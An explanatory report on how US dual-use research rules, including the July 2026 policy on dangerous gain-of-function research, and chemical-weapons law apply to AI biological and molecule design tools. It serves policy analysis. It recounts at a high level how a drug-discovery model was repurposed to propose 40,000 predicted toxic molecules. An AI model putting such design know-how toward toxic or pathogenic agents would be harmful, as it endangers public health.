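# Dual-use research rules and AI design tools in biology and chemistry: how they treat individual researchers and large companies

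## What counts as dual-use research of concern, and what are AI design tools?

Dual-use research is scientific work done for legitimate reasons whose results could also be used to cause harm. Since 2012 the United States government has had a formal policy for overseeing the small part of this research in the life sciences that it judges most dangerous. The policy developed around laboratories, where people handle living agents and a university or company can monitor the work. AI models now do some of the design before anyone handles a sample, and their users range from the largest technology companies to individuals working alone at home. How well the older rules fit these users depends on what the rules count as concerning and what the models produce.

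Much life-science research is dual use in the broad sense that it yields something a person could misuse, according to the National Institutes of Health's official Q&A, *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014). Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is far narrower. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) defined it as life-science research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

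The definition excludes research with only a remote possibility of harm. Because the misuse has to be direct, it presumably also excludes results that would become dangerous only after years of further work. But it does include information on its own, so a paper or a data file can be of concern even though nobody could fall ill from handling it.

### Where the category came from

The idea of dual-use research of concern took its present shape after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a study of how biological research might help an attacker. Biologists usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chair. The committee found that new laws controlled who could possess dangerous pathogens, and that older guidelines on genetic engineering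 protected laboratory workers and their surroundings. But no official body had the authority or the responsibility to assess whether a planned experiment's risk of misuse outweighed its benefit.

The committee proposed to fill the gap with prior review of seven classes of "experiments of concern", which would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent or more transmissible, change the hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The biosafety committees that many universities already had (about 400 had registered with the National Institutes of Health) would review experiments first and send hard cases to a national panel. Journals would oversee publication voluntarily. The committee also held that every biologist has a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to biological warfare. This duty applied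 wherever a biologist worked, whereas the biosafety committees were mostly at institutions with federal money.

The government acted on another of the proposals by setting up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board helped to formalise the DURC label, according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), and the 2012 policy adapted the board's definition. By then, a dispute had begun over whether journals should publish certain influenza experiments.

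The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they ran or funded. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) gave research institutions matching duties from September 2015. Both policies covered only projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and that also produced, aimed to produce or were reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven effects. These effects resemble the 2004 classes, but the government dropped weaponisation as a separate class and added work that makes a host population more susceptible and work that recreates an eradicated or extinct agent.

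The National Institutes of Health gave a practical reason for limiting the list to 15 entries: such oversight would be new to many institutions, and a short list would let them start small. A list also lets scientists tell at once whether it applies to their work. But modern biotechnology often works with parts of organisms, and what makes a part dangerous is what it does rather than which species it came from. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that experts had criticised pathogen lists on such grounds for more than a decade, and they argue that anyone testing AI models should look for dangerous capabilities instead. American policy has since moved the same way. A broader 2024 policy never became established practice, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*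 dropped the list and replaced DURC with a category called dangerous gain-of-function research.

### How institutional review works

The oversight system has outlasted the category, and the 2014 policy shows most clearly how it works, starting with funding. An institution that applied for federal life-science funds had to certify that it complied with the policy. If it received such funds and also worked with a listed agent, the policy covered all its work with listed agents, including projects funded by a private donor.

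The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, made the first assessment. As soon as a project involved a listed agent, the investigator had to notify the institutional review entity (IRE) and state whether any of the seven effects was likely. The IRE was a committee of at least five people with broad enough expertise to judge the work. It could be an existing biosafety committee or a committee run by a neighbouring institution or a commercial firm. Members who were involved in the project or had a direct financial interest had to recuse themselves.

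The committee then checked whether the project used a listed agent, whether it was likely to have one of the effects, and, if so, whether it met the definition of DURC. Suppose a laboratory wanted to build a faster diagnostic test for a listed bacterium without changing the organism. The committee would confirm the agent, find none of the effects, and end its review. The investigator would just keep watching for changes.

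A project that met the definition needed a plan for reducing the risk. The institution had 30 days after its review to notify the funding agency and 90 days after the DURC finding to send a draft plan. The agency was supposed to settle the plan within 60 days of receiving the draft. The research was not supposed to go ahead until the agency had approved the plan, and the committee reviewed the plan every year. Under the 2012 policy, a plan might include a different experimental design, tighter security, a check that existing medicines work against whatever the research produces, or an agreement on how and when to publish. If these measures were not enough, the government could classify the work, withdraw the funding, or ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper.

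The DURC label did not ban research. The National Institutes of Health said that research with this label was often vitally important, and that the label alone did not mean scientists should stop the work or keep silent about it. The main penalty for ignoring the policy was financial, and it could affect the institution's other federal life-science grants as well as the offending project. That gave universities a strong reason to supervise their professors. Institutions with no federal life-science funding had no such reason, and the policy only encouraged them to set up similar oversight.

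How well this works depends on the people who run it. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the 2024 policy. Participants complained of vague terms and missing guidance, and one feared that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently. Their worries show how much such a system leaves to local judgement, but they are weak evidence about the older, simpler policies, because the participants were invited and no one had yet had to apply the policy they were discussing.

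A separate set of federal rules, the select agent regulations, controls the materials themselves. People who work with those agents must pass an FBI security assessment. But the regulations do not apply to research information, a gap that the DURC policies were meant to fill. This gap matters for AI models because they process and produce information.

### What the models take in and give out

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI model trained to do many kinds of task. It learns from very large amounts of text, including scientific papers. Users make requests in ordinary language, and the model produces text, computer code or a plan. For example, a brewer could describe a stalled fermentation and get a list of likely causes.

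Design tools are more specialised. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" for systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. The input is usually a sequence, a structure or a description of the desired shape, and the output is a prediction or a set of candidate designs. Pannu and colleagues use a wider term, "biological AI models", which also includes systems that only predict or analyse.

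Suppose a company wants a laundry detergent enzyme that survives hot water. Lynda Stuart, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), described three AI tools that would suit the job. RFdiffusion generates a new protein structure. ProteinMPNN then chooses amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that structure. RoseTTAFold predicts a structure from a sequence, so the designer can check whether the chosen sequence is likely to fold as intended. The company ends up with a file of candidate sequences, each a string of letters.

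*Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review article, describes AlphaMissense, which estimates the likely effect of a genetic mutation, and DiffDock, which predicts how a small molecule will bind to a protein. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, can support design at the scale of a whole genome.

Generative chemistry models do a similar job for small molecules. Their developers train them on large collections of known compounds. The user specifies the desired properties or a starting molecule, and the model returns the structures of new candidates, often as lines of text. A paint manufacturer might ask for a pigment of a certain colour that does not fade in sunlight. Stuart considered molecule-design tools especially powerful because the task is comparatively simple and the data are plentiful.

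None of this software is easy for a newcomer, who has to know which tool fits the problem, format the input, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass the results from one program to the next. AI agents can do much of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, defines an agent as a system that adds planning, memory and outside tools to a general-purpose model so that it can carry out a complex task by itself. The detergent company could describe its goal to an agent in a sentence, and the agent would choose the programs, run them in order, discard the weak candidates and return a ranked list.

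The boundary between language models and biological design tools was never firm. In 2023 Sandbrink thought that language models with further training on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools. A law that applies to only one kind of model therefore has to set a cutoff on a continuum.

### From a design to a material

A file of sequences cannot infect or poison anybody. To find out whether the detergent enzyme works, someone has to obtain DNA that encodes it, get cells to produce the protein, purify it and test it in a wash. Many candidates will fail, and the failures guide the next round of design. Bioengineers call this loop design-build-test-learn. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a paper from an American research consortium, says AI tools have sped it up. Stuart said in 2025 that the gains were greatest in producing ideas and designs,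 and smaller in the physical work. She said designers were "just generating hypotheses that are on a computer".

Building and testing also require skills that nobody has fully written down. Sandbrink distinguishes manual skill, which a chatbot can hardly teach, from small undocumented adjustments to a procedure, which an expert could put into words. An AI assistant might well supply those adjustments. Machines can also replace some of the manual work. Pannu and colleagues describe cloud laboratories, which are automated facilities that researchers pay to use remotely. More than fifteen years ago, a robot named Adam was already identifying the functions of yeast genes by itself. Better designs would also reduce the need for testing, because a design that works at the first attempt needs little of it.

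The gap between a design and a biological agent makes the purchase of DNA a natural place for a check. Stuart was talking about when a design becomes an agent, but the DURC definition also covered knowledge that someone could directly misapply, so a reliable design for something dangerous could have met it while still a file. An untested guess probably could not have met it, though telling the two apart may take laboratory work.

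### Five kinds of actor

Who is responsible for a design depends a good deal on where its designer works. An independent researcher works outside any institution with a review body, so no committee sees the project unless the researcher seeks one out. An academic group may be small, perhaps a professor and four students, but it belongs to a university that could lose federal grants and usually has a biosafety committee. Academic groups also build tools that others depend on, such as RFdiffusion.

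A young company funded by private investment can have its own laboratory and experienced scientists and still fall outside the funding condition. Any review it has is mostly by choice or because an investor or customer insists.

People can also alter open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download and run. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes what a model can do at a small fraction of the cost of building it. The person who does this may be a student, an employee or a hobbyist, and may have no laboratory experience. The original developer has no control over the altered copy.

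A large developer is a company whose computing power, spending or revenue brings it under laws on the most capable AI models. Anyone else who builds or alters models is a small developer, whether a person, an academic group or a young company.

The categories "individual" and "small" overlap but are not the same. A professor is an individual who works under an institution's rules, a start-up with sixty employees is small but not an individual, and a consultant who works alone is both. But the 2014 policy and the U.S. Government's 2026 policy each count a sole proprietorship as an institution if it conducts the relevant research. This classification changes little for a consultant without federal life-science funding, because both policies only encourage such a consultant to arrange some oversight.

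## Do United States research rules cover work done only on a computer?

United States research rules mostly do not cover work done only on a computer. Federal research policy does not prohibit someone from training or using a design tool if they don't plan to make what it proposes, unless the work involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. But at a university that takes federal life-science money, somebody still has to check the project against the policy, and a researcher who applies for such money has to sign a statement about it.

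### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the DURC policies with separate guidance on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), set up two categories. The first was roughly the old DURC, with a longer list of agents and nine effects instead of seven. The second covered research likely to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, for which the funder's department had to convene a review panel. Both categories depended on the agent or pathogen involved. The policy mentioned in silico research, which is done entirely on a computer, only in a later part headed "Research Outside of Policy Scope".

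There the government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever funded it, if it could lead to models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. An institution that followed this advice would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and data. Few projects would have come under it. For example, a tool that only predicts whether a mutation is harmful would not have, because it doesn't design anything. A university that ignored the advice risked no penalty, because the binding duties applied only to the two categories.

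The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", or DGOF research. Two days after the order was signed, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, for which universities had already written procedures. The replacement was due by early September 2025 but came more than ten months late.

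### What the July 2026 policy covers

The new U.S. Government policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To count as DGOF, research must be "with a biological agent" and must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. It must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society.

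The outcomes closely match the seven effects in the old DURC policies, but a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes, with similar consequences, is "potential DGOF". It can receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the full definition. Projects labelled DURC could proceed under certain conditions, but those labelled DGOF lose their federal funding.

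Two sentences in the July 2026 policy deal directly with computation. The first applies the policy when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that results from in silico research and would meet either definition. Under the second, purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an ...". That exception covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Officials are supposed to publish lists of these as appropriate.

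OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described this group as a new oversight body that will review how scientists use the technology. That description seems to overstate the group's role, because the policy gives it no deadline and no power over any project.

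### From attestation to penalty

Before applying for federal life-science money, the principal investigator must decide whether the project meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, and attest to the answer in writing. The U.S. Government expects investigators to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones. Most will presumably give a negative attestation, meaning that neither definition applies.

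An investigator who thinks a definition may apply takes the project to the institution's review committee, the IRE. Its members must know enough life science to judge potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but none of them has to understand machine learning. The investigator and the committee write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application is submitted. The institution's contact for DGOF research certifies that each application is accurate and truthful.

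The funding agency checks the attestations for projects that investigators have misjudged. If it is considering a potential DGOF project, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place.

These papers go to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for certain emergencies and national security projects. Its members are supposed to cover fields including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. Neither AI nor computational biology is on the list, though the panel may add other fields.

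The American magazine Reason (2025) had objected that the 2024 policy left funders such as NIH to decide which experiments qualified for the toughest scrutiny. The new panel partly addresses this objection because it can check investigators' attestations. But the funding agencies set up the panel and still make the final decision about money.

Once a project has its grant, the committee reviews the plan at least once a year. An investigator whose work may have become DGOF research must stop the work immediately and notify the committee, the institutional contact and the funding agency within 24 hours. The July 2026 policy also lets the panel audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. That figure is a maximum, so the panel could audit none and still be within it.

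An investigator who deliberately gives a false negative attestation, or who fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research, can lose current federal research funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science funding. The government may also treat a grant recipient's violation as the institution's own. New grants will make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception. These penalties depend on federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping DGOF research nationwide would take new legislation.

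### Which deadlines have passed

Much of this machinery did not exist when the policy appeared. The government set deadlines for building it, counted from the policy's issuance.

| Deadline | What has to happen | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the independent review body | Passed; unclear whether agencies met it |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to institutions; officials draw up the list of entities of concern | Passed; unclear whether they met it |
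| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up a review committee, name a contact and arrange annual training; agencies put the new terms into grants | Still to come |

Counting from the release on 28 July moves each date back by eight days, but the first two have still passed. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift its suspension of potential DGOF projects once the guidance and the review body were in place. It had been identifying and pausing such projects since 2025.

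Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, is the best public clue to what happened next. The list includes an NIH notice dated 16 November, and it still describes the projects as paused and advises institutions to keep watching for guidance. This does not prove that NIH was late, because the notice came one day before the deadline and such lists can lag. An agency that missed the November deadline could also point to another passage in the policy, which gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance. Universities have the same 180 days to set up the committees that will apply it.

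### Not prohibited, but not exempt

The statement that purely computational research is "not prohibited" concerns what the government will refuse to fund. Separately, the July 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science funds to evaluate "all proposed or ongoing life sciences research" against the policy's definitions. Life-science research explicitly includes genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics, so a project to train a protein design model fits that description whether a biology or computer science department runs it.

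A client note from the law firm Butler Snow, *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, describes the duty just as broadly. In November the Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research. Both are right, because the note describes the duty to evaluate and the report describes the ban on funding.

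Such an evaluation would apparently always find that a modelling project inside the United States is not DGOF research, however good the model is and whatever it designs. DGOF research has to be "with a biological agent", and a sequence in a computer file isn't one. The U.S. Government defines biological agents as microorganisms, toxins, infectious material and their components, natural or synthetic, that can cause harm.

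Work done only on a computer can create an "information hazard" and still fall outside the definition, because work must meet both parts of it. An information hazard is roughly the harm that could follow when dangerous knowledge spreads. A model that produced reliable designs for something dangerous would be an example. Such a hazard can count as a significant negative consequence for society, which satisfies the second part, but the first would still be missing. The information hazard wording does matter for laboratory work, where publishing a result may be riskier than storing the organism.

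An agency would find it harder to interpret "with a biological agent" as including work on an agent's genome data than to interpret the executive order's wording, research "on" an infectious agent or toxin, that way. This interpretation would also conflict with the sentence on computation. If a purely computational project could be DGOF research, the government would be banning it while also declaring it "not prohibited".

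That argument does not settle the matter for potential DGOF research, which is not prohibited either and only needs review. An agency could in principle require review of some modelling projects without contradicting the sentence on computation. But it would have to interpret "with" very loosely, and the policy's first sentence on computation, about plans to create or modify an agent, suggests that the drafters were thinking of physically making agents. The agencies could settle this with one sentence in their guidance.

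The rules on international research, by contrast, apply even when the work involves no biological agent. Federal money cannot pay for a modelling project in a country of concern. If the work takes place in any other country with inadequate oversight and could reasonably pose a threat, the funder must first assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it. For a professor who designs proteins with a laboratory abroad, these rules may be the only parts of the policy that can stop the project.

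Some scientists, including some who favour tighter regulation, fear that vague wording in the new policy will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary. The health department's summary calls the policy the U.S. Government's "single, clear standard", but their concern is reasonable. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but the policy doesn't define a "substantial" risk, the term on which the funding ban depends. It is also inconsistent about who needs a review committee. One passage requires a committee only where research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. An institute that does only computational biology would need a committee under the second passage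 but probably not under the first.

### One project in three stages

Suppose a group at a federally funded university wants to use phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, to protect pear orchards from a bacterial disease.

At first the group only trains a model on the genomes of known phages and uses it to design new ones that should infect more strains of the bacterium. A private foundation pays for the work, but the university still has to evaluate the project under the July 2026 policy, because that duty covers all life-science research there, whoever funds it. Neither definition applies, because the group has not handled an agent and does not plan to. If a federal agency had paid, the investigator would also have signed a negative attestation, which the review body could audit. Either way, the policy does not stop the group from publishing the model and the designs.

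A year later the group applies for a federal grant to build two hundred of the phages and test them on infected leaves. Because the proposal includes a plan to create something that came out of in silico research, the investigator has to work through the definitions. Read literally, they cover a phage, because biological agents include viruses that harm any living organism, and phages harm bacteria. Infecting more strains changes the host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The remaining test is whether the project could have significant negative consequences for society. Clearing a disease out of orchards would not, and a group confident of this could give a negative attestation.

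But a committee member might point out that the phages could also kill soil bacteria that farmers depend on. Damage to agriculture or the environment counts, so this could be potential DGOF research. The funding agency would then need the full assessment, the plan and the review body's recommendation before it could fund the work. The group might offer to leave out the designs with the broadest predicted range and keep all the work in a sealed greenhouse.

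Once the grant arrives, the group orders DNA, which is subject to separate screening rules, and grows the phages. Each year the committee checks that the group is following the plan. If one phage kills more kinds of bacteria than the model predicted, and this raises the risk, the investigator halts the work and tells the committee, the institutional contact and the agency. If the result may amount to DGOF research, the 24-hour limit applies, and federal money cannot support that work.

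The policy's review procedure starts when the group writes in a grant application that it intends to build the designs, although the designs themselves have not changed. By then, anyone may have been able to download the model for a year.

### Should the rules cover computation?

In April 2025, a month before the executive order, the National Academies brought together 250 people from government, industry, universities and charities to discuss computer-based (in silico) research. The meeting was about how scientists should share such work, but many participants thought oversight had to begin earlier, when researchers plan and fund it. They noted that existing criteria came mainly from laboratory experiments and that the frameworks needed to expand to cover computation explicitly. The proceedings record individual views, make no joint recommendation, and are a poor guide to the size of the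 risk, though they present the arguments well.

Most in silico research is harmless, which is the first reason to leave it out of the rules. Alex John London, an ethicist who co-chaired the National Academies workshop, thought all of it might have some dual-use potential but only a small portion raised clear concerns. A rule for the whole field would mostly produce paperwork about harmless projects, and smaller organisations may not have the staff for in-depth reviews.

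Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, told the National Academies audience that it was nearly impossible to predict how a design would perform in the laboratory or how a malicious person might use it. She also warned that restrictions have drawbacks. She said there are gaps in what scientists know about the bird flu strain now circulating in birds and cows because research on bird flu is difficult to do.

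These arguments support a check at the point of building, which the July 2026 policy includes. They are less convincing about models, because people the developer has never met can use a model to do harm. As Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the National Academies workshop, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." A review of the orchard group's greenhouse plans cannot prevent someone else from misusing a copy of its model.

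Journals cannot reliably fill this gap. The virologist Michael Imperiale, who had served on the government's biosecurity advisory board, considered the publication stage "way too late" to stop dangerous work. Anthony Gitter, who studies AI models at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies meeting that many people building these tools do not care about publications and post their models online instead.

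The value of testing as a barrier also depends on how good the tools are. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center said at the National Academies meeting that a design tool does not have to be fully accurate to be effective. Lynda Stuart, who had described designs as hypotheses on a computer, agreed. She thought the ability to discard bad candidates mattered more than the ability to generate candidates, because it reduces the remaining laboratory work. Even so, she judged in April 2025 that the benefits outweighed the risks, though she expected the models to improve.

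So the disagreement is largely about whether reviewers can judge a model before anyone builds what it designs. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard about two experiences that point in different directions. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, who had taken part in a study of weaknesses in DNA screening, described how the study was reviewed before publication. He said reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have outsized influence because the authors removed information until everyone was satisfied.

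Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, asked outside experts to assess a protein model before release, and they agreed fairly easily. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. Two anecdotes from companies prove little, but they suggest that reviewers do better with a narrow question than with a broad one about what could go wrong.

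Brase told the National Academies workshop that Livermore was already extending its DURC reviews to computational research, but lacked the tools and policies to make decisions systematically and defensibly. Some participants suggested that researchers register in silico projects in advance, with a risk assessment even for the least worrying projects. Others preferred a tiered system that kept the strongest measures for the most serious threats, or "if-then" rules. One such rule would require expert review before publication if a model could design a new pathogen with high fidelity.

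Universal registration looks hard to justify if London was right that so little of the work is concerning. The if-then rule is easier to justify, and the U.S. government had already written most of one in 2024, when it singled out models that directly enable the design of dangerous agents. The rule would miss some risks. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory warned the National Academies workshop that epidemic simulations, which don't design agents, could also be misused. But a committee could answer the rule's narrower question for most projects in a few minutes.

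Adding the 2024 question would also fit the July 2026 policy rather well. Funded institutions already have to evaluate their computational biology, but under definitions that a purely domestic modelling project can hardly ever meet. Including the question in that evaluation, with an expert review before release when the answer is yes, would make the evaluation useful with little extra work. Agencies could recommend this in their guidance, but it is less certain that they could require it under the present policy. Committees made up of life scientists would also need somebody who understands the models.

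## Is there a similar rule for chemistry?

No U.S. federal policy requires chemists, or companies that design molecules on a computer, to submit a project to a committee because someone might misuse the result. Instead, an international ban on chemical weapons applies based on how people intend to use a chemical, and other rules control the chemicals themselves. Officials wrote these rules with stockpiles and factories in mind, but people can use a design tool without either.

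The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy counts "biologically derived toxins" as biological agents but covers no other chemicals. It therefore applies to a poison made by a frog but not to an equally strong one invented on a computer. It is less clear whether the policy covers a laboratory-made copy of the frog's poison. Agencies may have to decide whether "biologically derived" describes the molecule or the particular batch.

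A drug company with federal life-science funding has to evaluate its projects too, but the evaluation of a project to design ordinary small molecules ends almost immediately because no biological agent is involved.

The reviews that chemists do face are about accidents. Workplace safety rules require laboratories to have a written plan for protecting staff from hazardous chemicals. A manufacturer must also notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new industrial chemical, so the agency can assess the risks to health and the environment. Small quantities for research are exempt. Neither process is meant to check whether someone else could misuse the work.

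### A demonstration by a very small company

The best-known example of a design tool proposing dangerous chemicals comes from scientists who were preparing a conference talk to warn about misuse. Spiez Convergence is a Swiss conference, held every two years, on how new science could affect chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to talk about how somebody might misuse such technology. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's scientists and their co-authors wrote afterwards, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

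Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues used the company's drug-discovery software to generate 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic in less than six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Some were known chemical weapons and others were new. The team published an account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

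The 40,000 molecules are predictions. The team did not make or test any of them, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the software estimated. The exercise also did not show that anyone could make the new ones, which may be difficult even for a skilled chemist. It did show that the design step took little effort. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work felt surreal because it so closely resembled the company's normal business. The authors called Collaborations a very small company in a field of many hundreds.

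No oversight rule required anyone to review the exercise beforehand. Although the company had federal funding, through National Institutes of Health grants for its machine-learning software, the DURC policies of the time covered only work with listed agents and toxins, and the team handled none. The exercise would also fall outside the July 2026 policy. King's College London reported the authors as saying that drug-discovery scientists receive no training in thinking about misuse, and that machine-learning research does not require such training.

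Their proposals were much weaker than a compulsory committee. They wanted applicants for research funding to describe the wider effects of their work, and universities to improve ethics training, especially for computing students. They also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical ends. Their most practical suggestion was that developers keep their models on their own servers, let the public use them through a controlled interface, and share code and data only on request.

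Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite the example in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* to support safeguards that consider what a system does and what its user intends. They also describe two later systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, in which a language model planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment. Experts built both systems, so neither shows what a beginner could do. But they make it less safe to assume that a chemical designed on a computer won't be made without a chemist.

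In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that some researchers think people could misuse AI to produce dangerous chemical compounds. It pointed to a Senate bill, S. 3952, that would guard against the use of AI to develop chemical and other threats.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and binds more than 190 countries. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this test the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI models. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

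A farmer who keeps a few boxes of rat poison in a grain store does not have a chemical weapon, but someone who buys the same boxes to poison a neighbour does, at least by the treaty's wording. A man with forty tonnes of it and no grain would look suspicious, because that quantity does not fit the purpose of killing rats.

Because the test depends on purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody had thought of in 1997. If a design tool proposes a new toxic molecule and somebody makes it to hurt people, that molecule is a chemical weapon even if no committee has added it to a list.

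The Convention's lists mainly determine what governments declare and where inspectors go. Its three schedules group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely legitimate industry uses them. Governments declare plants that exceed certain amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a share of them. For Schedule 3, which contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, the threshold for declaring a plant is 30 tonnes a year. The thresholds for more dangerous chemicals are much lower, but all of them are amounts of a substance, so they don't apply to a file of molecular structures.

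The lists also change slowly. Member states made their first additions in 2019, more than a year after attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal, but before the change, a plant making that agent would not have had to be declared as a maker of scheduled chemicals.

Funding also limits the inspections. In its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK Government supported a return to 241 industry inspections, which implies that the OPCW now carries out fewer. In October, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that American support for the organisation was in danger, after the United States halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

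### How the ban reaches one person

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to extend its prohibitions to everyone on their territory through criminal law, which the United States did in 1998. Section 229 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, make, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help somebody else do so. Its definition of a chemical weapon follows the treaty's. The law has no funding condition or minimum size, so it covers professors, start-ups and people working in garages, a much wider reach than any DURC policy has had.

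*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested the limits of that reach. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer and bought another online. Over several months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and put the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front door handle. The friend noticed the chemicals most of the time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors filmed Bond, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon and stealing mail. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

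All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Six of them, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that Congress had not clearly meant section 229 to cover a purely local assault, which the state could prosecute. The other three thought the statute covered what Bond had done, but that Congress had no power to make it a federal crime. The majority added that the federal government could still prosecute assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

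So the federal ban can apply to an individual acting alone, though its lower limit is vague. The case also shows how late enforcement starts. Nobody checked why Bond wanted the chemical she ordered, and the investigation began only after the victim complained.

A person who only designs a molecule is even less likely to fall under section 229. The word "develop" might include designing a weapon that somebody intends to build, and the statute also covers attempts and conspiracies, but prosecutors would have to prove the intent. A file of structures would be poor evidence by itself, because it could look much like the output of ordinary drug research, as it did to Urbina. A developer who publishes a design tool for honest reasons has presumably not "knowingly" helped anyone make a weapon, even if a user later makes one.

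### Exports, plants and precursors

Export controls apply more directly to software. The Commerce Department requires licences to ship many precursors and certain chemical-making equipment to particular countries, and its rules also cover related software and technical knowledge. The United States coordinates its lists with the Australia Group, an informal group of about forty governments. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows the buyer will use it for chemical weapons, which is another test of purpose. The U.S. Government left all these controls in place when it issued the July 2026 policy.

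These rules apply when something goes abroad or reaches a foreign national, and they generally exempt software and research that are already public. They may matter a lot to a company that sells molecule-design software to foreign customers, but they have little effect on models whose weights are public.

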